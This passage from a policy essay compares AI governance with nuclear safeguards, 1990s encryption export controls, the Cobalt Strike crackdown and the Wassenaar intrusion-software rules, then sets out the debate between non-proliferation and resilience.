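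*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, adds that Khan was allowed to take documents home to translate and that he asked colleagues to photograph drawings. It blames Dutch security for much of what happened. Officials assumed anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge designs, although clearances were not designed to stop nuclear technology from spreading.

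Even with the blueprints, Pakistan did not have enough enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s, years after it first enriched uranium in April 1978. In the meantime it had to buy components such as steel tubes and the electronics that control centrifuge motors, so controls on parts could still have delayed it after the designs leaked.

Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea. A Malaysian company that made parts for his network said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, almost thirty years after Khan's theft from a commercial supplier, authorities intercepted a German ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Inspectors had by then found an Iranian enrichment programme based on Urenco's designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm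 Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

IAEA inspectors check a country's nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Nuclear Engineering International describes the procedure. The country declares what it has. Inspectors count items such as fuel rods, measure some of them independently, and compare the results with the declaration and the operator's records. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything. The basic sum is

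missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store of plutonium starts the year with 1,000 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should hold 1,050 kg. If inspectors find 1,042 kg, 8 kg is missing. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, and the agency aims to detect the loss of that much within a month (IAEA, 2026).

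Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they have to measure liquids and powders, which is less precise. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* revisits an argument that the IAEA cannot meet its own detection goals at such large plants. The 8 kg threshold for a significant quantity may also be too high. The centre's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an estimate that a skilled weapon-maker could build a 20-kiloton bomb with 3 kg of plutonium.

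An audit also cannot find what a country has never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. The programme's discovery prompted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to meet again in 1991, and the group then agreed on controls for dual-use goods and on the rule that France had resisted.

Inspectors also need continued access. After military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could not check the country's highly enriched uranium, and the check was overdue by the end of July. According to a later IAEA report (2026), the agency told Iran in January 2026 that without declarations and access it could not rule out that someone had diverted the material. This doesn't show that anyone had. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats prevented normal inspections.

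Even so, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. It can do this because bomb material is scarce, measurable and hard to make.

### Encryption in the 1990s

An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, a string of ones and zeros called bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has far more than any computer could try.

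In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall the episode in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The government argued that encryption would help criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police. It also proposed that encryption products include a "backdoor" that would let officials read any message.

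The 40-bit limit soon offered users little protection. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At that speed, a comparable search for a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

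Adversaries who wanted strong encryption had other sources for it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, which quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years under the Arms Export Control Act and closed the case in 1996 without charges. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

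In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, challenged the controls in court after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code is speech, and a federal judge agreed in 1996, as did an appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first, so the Supreme Court never settled the question. The precedent is also an uncertain guide to AI, because nobody can read a model's weights as an argument or a set of instructions, the way a programmer can read source code.

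Businesses also pressed for looser export rules, because online banks and shops needed strong encryption and American software companies were losing foreign sales. The government relaxed them in stages. In 1996 it let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

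For most of the 1990s, US export controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products used abroad by people who gave encryption no thought. The controls probably helped American intelligence agencies read the messages of opportunistic criminals and careless officials, though any such successes are secret. They did little to stop sophisticated adversaries, or even careful amateurs who knew about PGP, from using strong encryption.

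The damage from the export limits was easier to see. Foreign customers received encryption that a student could break, and American companies had to maintain a weak version of their products alongside a strong one. The weak encryption also remained in software, including software Americans used, after the law no longer required it. In 2015 researchers discovered the FREAK attack, which could make many browsers and websites use the weak keys that software makers had once added for export. By then, breaking such a key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing.

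### Cobalt Strike

Security teams use Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder. They take control of some of a client's computers and send them commands from a control server, while the client's staff try to notice and respond. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* dates the program to 2012. The security company Fortra bought it in 2020.

The maker checks buyers before selling a licence, but it cannot control a copy on somebody else's computer. Criminals altered older versions to run without a licence and sold them on illegal marketplaces. In 2021 attackers used one of these "cracked" copies against Ireland's health service. They took over more than 80% of its computer system and forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline, according to Microsoft. Over two years, hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

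Fortra had already taken some steps against abuse, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%* notes. In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and an association of healthcare organisations began a larger effort by asking an American court for permission to seize the web addresses of criminals' control servers. They seized more than 200, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They also cut the time between finding an unauthorised server and shutting it down to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In June 2024, a British-led police operation had nearly 600 more servers taken offline in a single week.

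In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of its software that it could see in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The figure is the company's own and leaves out copies that criminals had learned to hide. Some criminals had probably switched to substitutes such as Sliver, a free program that does much the same job. The number of attacks may therefore have fallen by much less than 80%.

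Still, the crackdown is evidence that a supplier can hinder misuse of software it cannot recall. It worked because a criminal's control server has to be reachable over the internet, where investigators can find it. It hardly affected honest customers, whose licensed copies kept working. But it came eleven years after the program's release and two years after the attack on Ireland's hospitals.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and intrusion software

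Governments have also tried to control hacking tools through export law. The Wassenaar Arrangement was founded in 1996 and has 42 member countries. They agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, then write those lists into their own laws. The arrangement is not a treaty, and every member must agree to any change to the lists.

In December 2013 the members added a control on systems and technology related to "intrusion software", meaning software that evades or defeats a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that abuse human rights. The control covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

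Security researchers objected that the word "technology" also covered their work. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's program and emails the company a working exploit. Her email would contain information on developing intrusion software, so on a broad reading she would need a licence to send it. When the US government proposed rules in May 2015, Google, Facebook and many security companies protested. Officials withdrew the proposal and sought to renegotiate with the other members.

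In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to report flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the control on software. The United States did not issue its own rule until October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision. The exemption was an improvement because it protects defenders based on the purpose of an exchange. An AI company would find the same test harder to apply because it usually doesn't know why a customer sent a request.

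The need for unanimity has since become a larger obstacle. In 2022 and 2023 Russia, a member, blocked most proposed changes. Several other members responded with their own controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment. A new entry for AI models would face the same veto, and the models it described might be out of date by the time it was adopted.

### How AI compares

AI doesn't match any one of these technologies, because its parts differ. Chips are physical objects, a hosted model is a service, and open weights are a file.

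| | Nuclear weapons technology | Encryption | Cobalt Strike | AI chips | Hosted models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scarce physical input? | Yes, plutonium or enriched uranium | No | No | Yes, output from a few advanced factories | Yes, many chips | Only the chips to run them |
| How cheap is copying? | Designs are cheap to copy, plants are not | Almost free | Almost free | Very expensive | Expensive without the weights | Almost free |
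| How many suppliers are there? | Few | Many | One, plus pirates | Very few | Several | Several, plus anyone with a copy |
| Can others see misuse? | Often, if inspectors have access | Rarely | Sometimes, through control servers | Rarely | Partly, by the provider | Not on a private machine |
| Does the same tool defend? | Hardly | Yes, mainly | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Can the supplier recall it? | Rarely, but it can withhold fuel and parts | No | No | Usually not | Yes, by closing accounts | No |

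Chips are the closest match to nuclear equipment. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* acknowledges that one company in Taiwan makes most of the best chips, using machines from one company in the Netherlands, but it predicts that this concentration will be temporary and cites reports of large-scale smuggling. Uranium enriched to 90% is also itself evidence of a possible weapon, whereas a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a translation model or searching for software flaws.

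Open-weight models resemble encryption in that many people can publish them, copies cross borders instantly, and one country's rules mainly restrain its own companies. But encryption chiefly protects its user, while an open-weight model can also help its user attack others. The winning argument in the encryption debate, that everyone is safer with the strong version, therefore applies less fully to AI.

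The crackdown on Cobalt Strike would also be harder to repeat with open-weight models. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that when a powerful model runs without a connection to a data centre, nobody can detect misuse or verify what the user is doing. Investigators may still find the servers an attacker uses for a break-in, but they would find nothing if the user had only asked the model for help with a pathogen.

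Hosted models have no close precedent among the three. Cobalt Strike's maker also chose its customers, but it had to send them the program. An AI company can keep the model and withdraw access within minutes, which gives it more control than any supplier of centrifuges or encryption software had. The company loses that control if somebody steals the weights. Such a theft would resemble Khan's, except that Pakistan needed about a decade to turn his blueprints into enough uranium for a bomb, while a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model the same day.

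### Non-proliferation or resilience

Some people want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely, as governments have tried to do with nuclear bomb material. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sets out their reasoning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, though she disagrees with it. They argue that advanced AI could make it much easier to release a new disease or attack a power grid. Enough people want to do such things that somebody will try, they say, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Since society cannot reliably stop these attacks today, they conclude that it must stop the attackers from getting the tools. Toner names Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as the clearest advocates. They want governments to track advanced chips, companies to guard the weights of dangerous models, and developers to build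 in safeguards against misuse.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this view some support. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Export controls were only one reason, because alliances and treaties also persuaded countries to do without a bomb. But the controls were useful even though they were imperfect, and Pakistan's long search for parts shows how a scarce component can slow even a determined state.

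Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI has no such component. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and some publish their code, data and methods. Training costs keep falling, so inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres. Malicious users would ignore a licensing law. AI Frontiers similarly argues that cartels work only if their members control something nobody else can get without them.

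Toner explains that falling costs make dangerous AI harder to monitor. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous computing centres, but a terrorist needs only a model good enough for a particular attack, and the cost of any given ability drops quickly once somebody has achieved it. She asks readers to imagine that each year a bomb needed less uranium, enriched to a lower level. Eventually the authorities would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

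Falling costs also limit what a control on chips can achieve. By Clark's estimate, the cost of training GPT-2 fell 200-fold in five years, halving about every eight months. If the cost of a dangerous ability falls at that rate, a control that doubles the price delays each buyer by about eight months, and one that raises it tenfold by a little over two years. The cost of other abilities may fall at a different rate, but as long as it keeps falling, a control that raises it by a fixed multiple delays buyers by a fixed time.

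Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study from the RAND research institute, uses the same logic to build a model in which an adversary acquires a capability once it is worth more to them than it costs. As costs fall, more people find it worth acquiring, so the burden of enforcement grows even if the policy stays the same. Sytsma concludes that controls work for a limited time, and that governments should use that time to protect the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models have become common. For a biological weapon, these could include synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment.

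Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They recommend early-warning systems, better defences for under-protected institutions such as hospitals and schools, rewards for people who report flaws, and wide access to AI for defenders. Most of these measures would help against attacks with or without AI. In their view, non-proliferation creates a single point of failure, because a policy of keeping one model secret offers no other protection if the model's weights leak. Relying on a few approved suppliers would also leave many products open to the same flaw, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows.

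Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a precedent from computer security. For years, free programs called fuzzers have fed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash, and found flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use fuzzers too, but software makers made them a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, and that at one time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites.

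Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders. Critics can reply that Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them. Power stations and factories often run old software that operators cannot shut down long enough to update. In biology, a disease may spread much faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. Resilience also requires money and cooperation from thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have built resilience poorly, and suggest that restrictions on AI companies look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone.

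There is also a dispute about freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary if it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal law-making. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 arguably had all three. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast such measures with an American bill from 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online, but the law that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. It therefore punished intent without restricting people such as chemistry teachers. An advocate of non-proliferation could answer that punishment after the fact is little use against an attack that kills a million people.

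The two sides' practical positions are closer than their slogans. Toner supports keeping new capabilities private for a while, and calls the time before they spread an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare. She finds that many people who speak of non-proliferation want only a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time, and that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Lawfare makes the same case for limiting access to hosted models, but notes that the public then waits longer for the benefits.

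Toner and supporters of non-proliferation still disagree about dangers for which no defence could be ready in time. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by a few months, which may be long enough to patch a browser but not to rebuild a power company's control systems or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Toner acknowledges that if AI advances very quickly, adaptation may fail to prevent a catastrophe. Supporters of non-proliferation would treat that as a reason to restrict access for as long as possible. Toner would rather start preparing sooner, and thinks developers can help by identifying dangerous abilities before anyone builds a model that has them.
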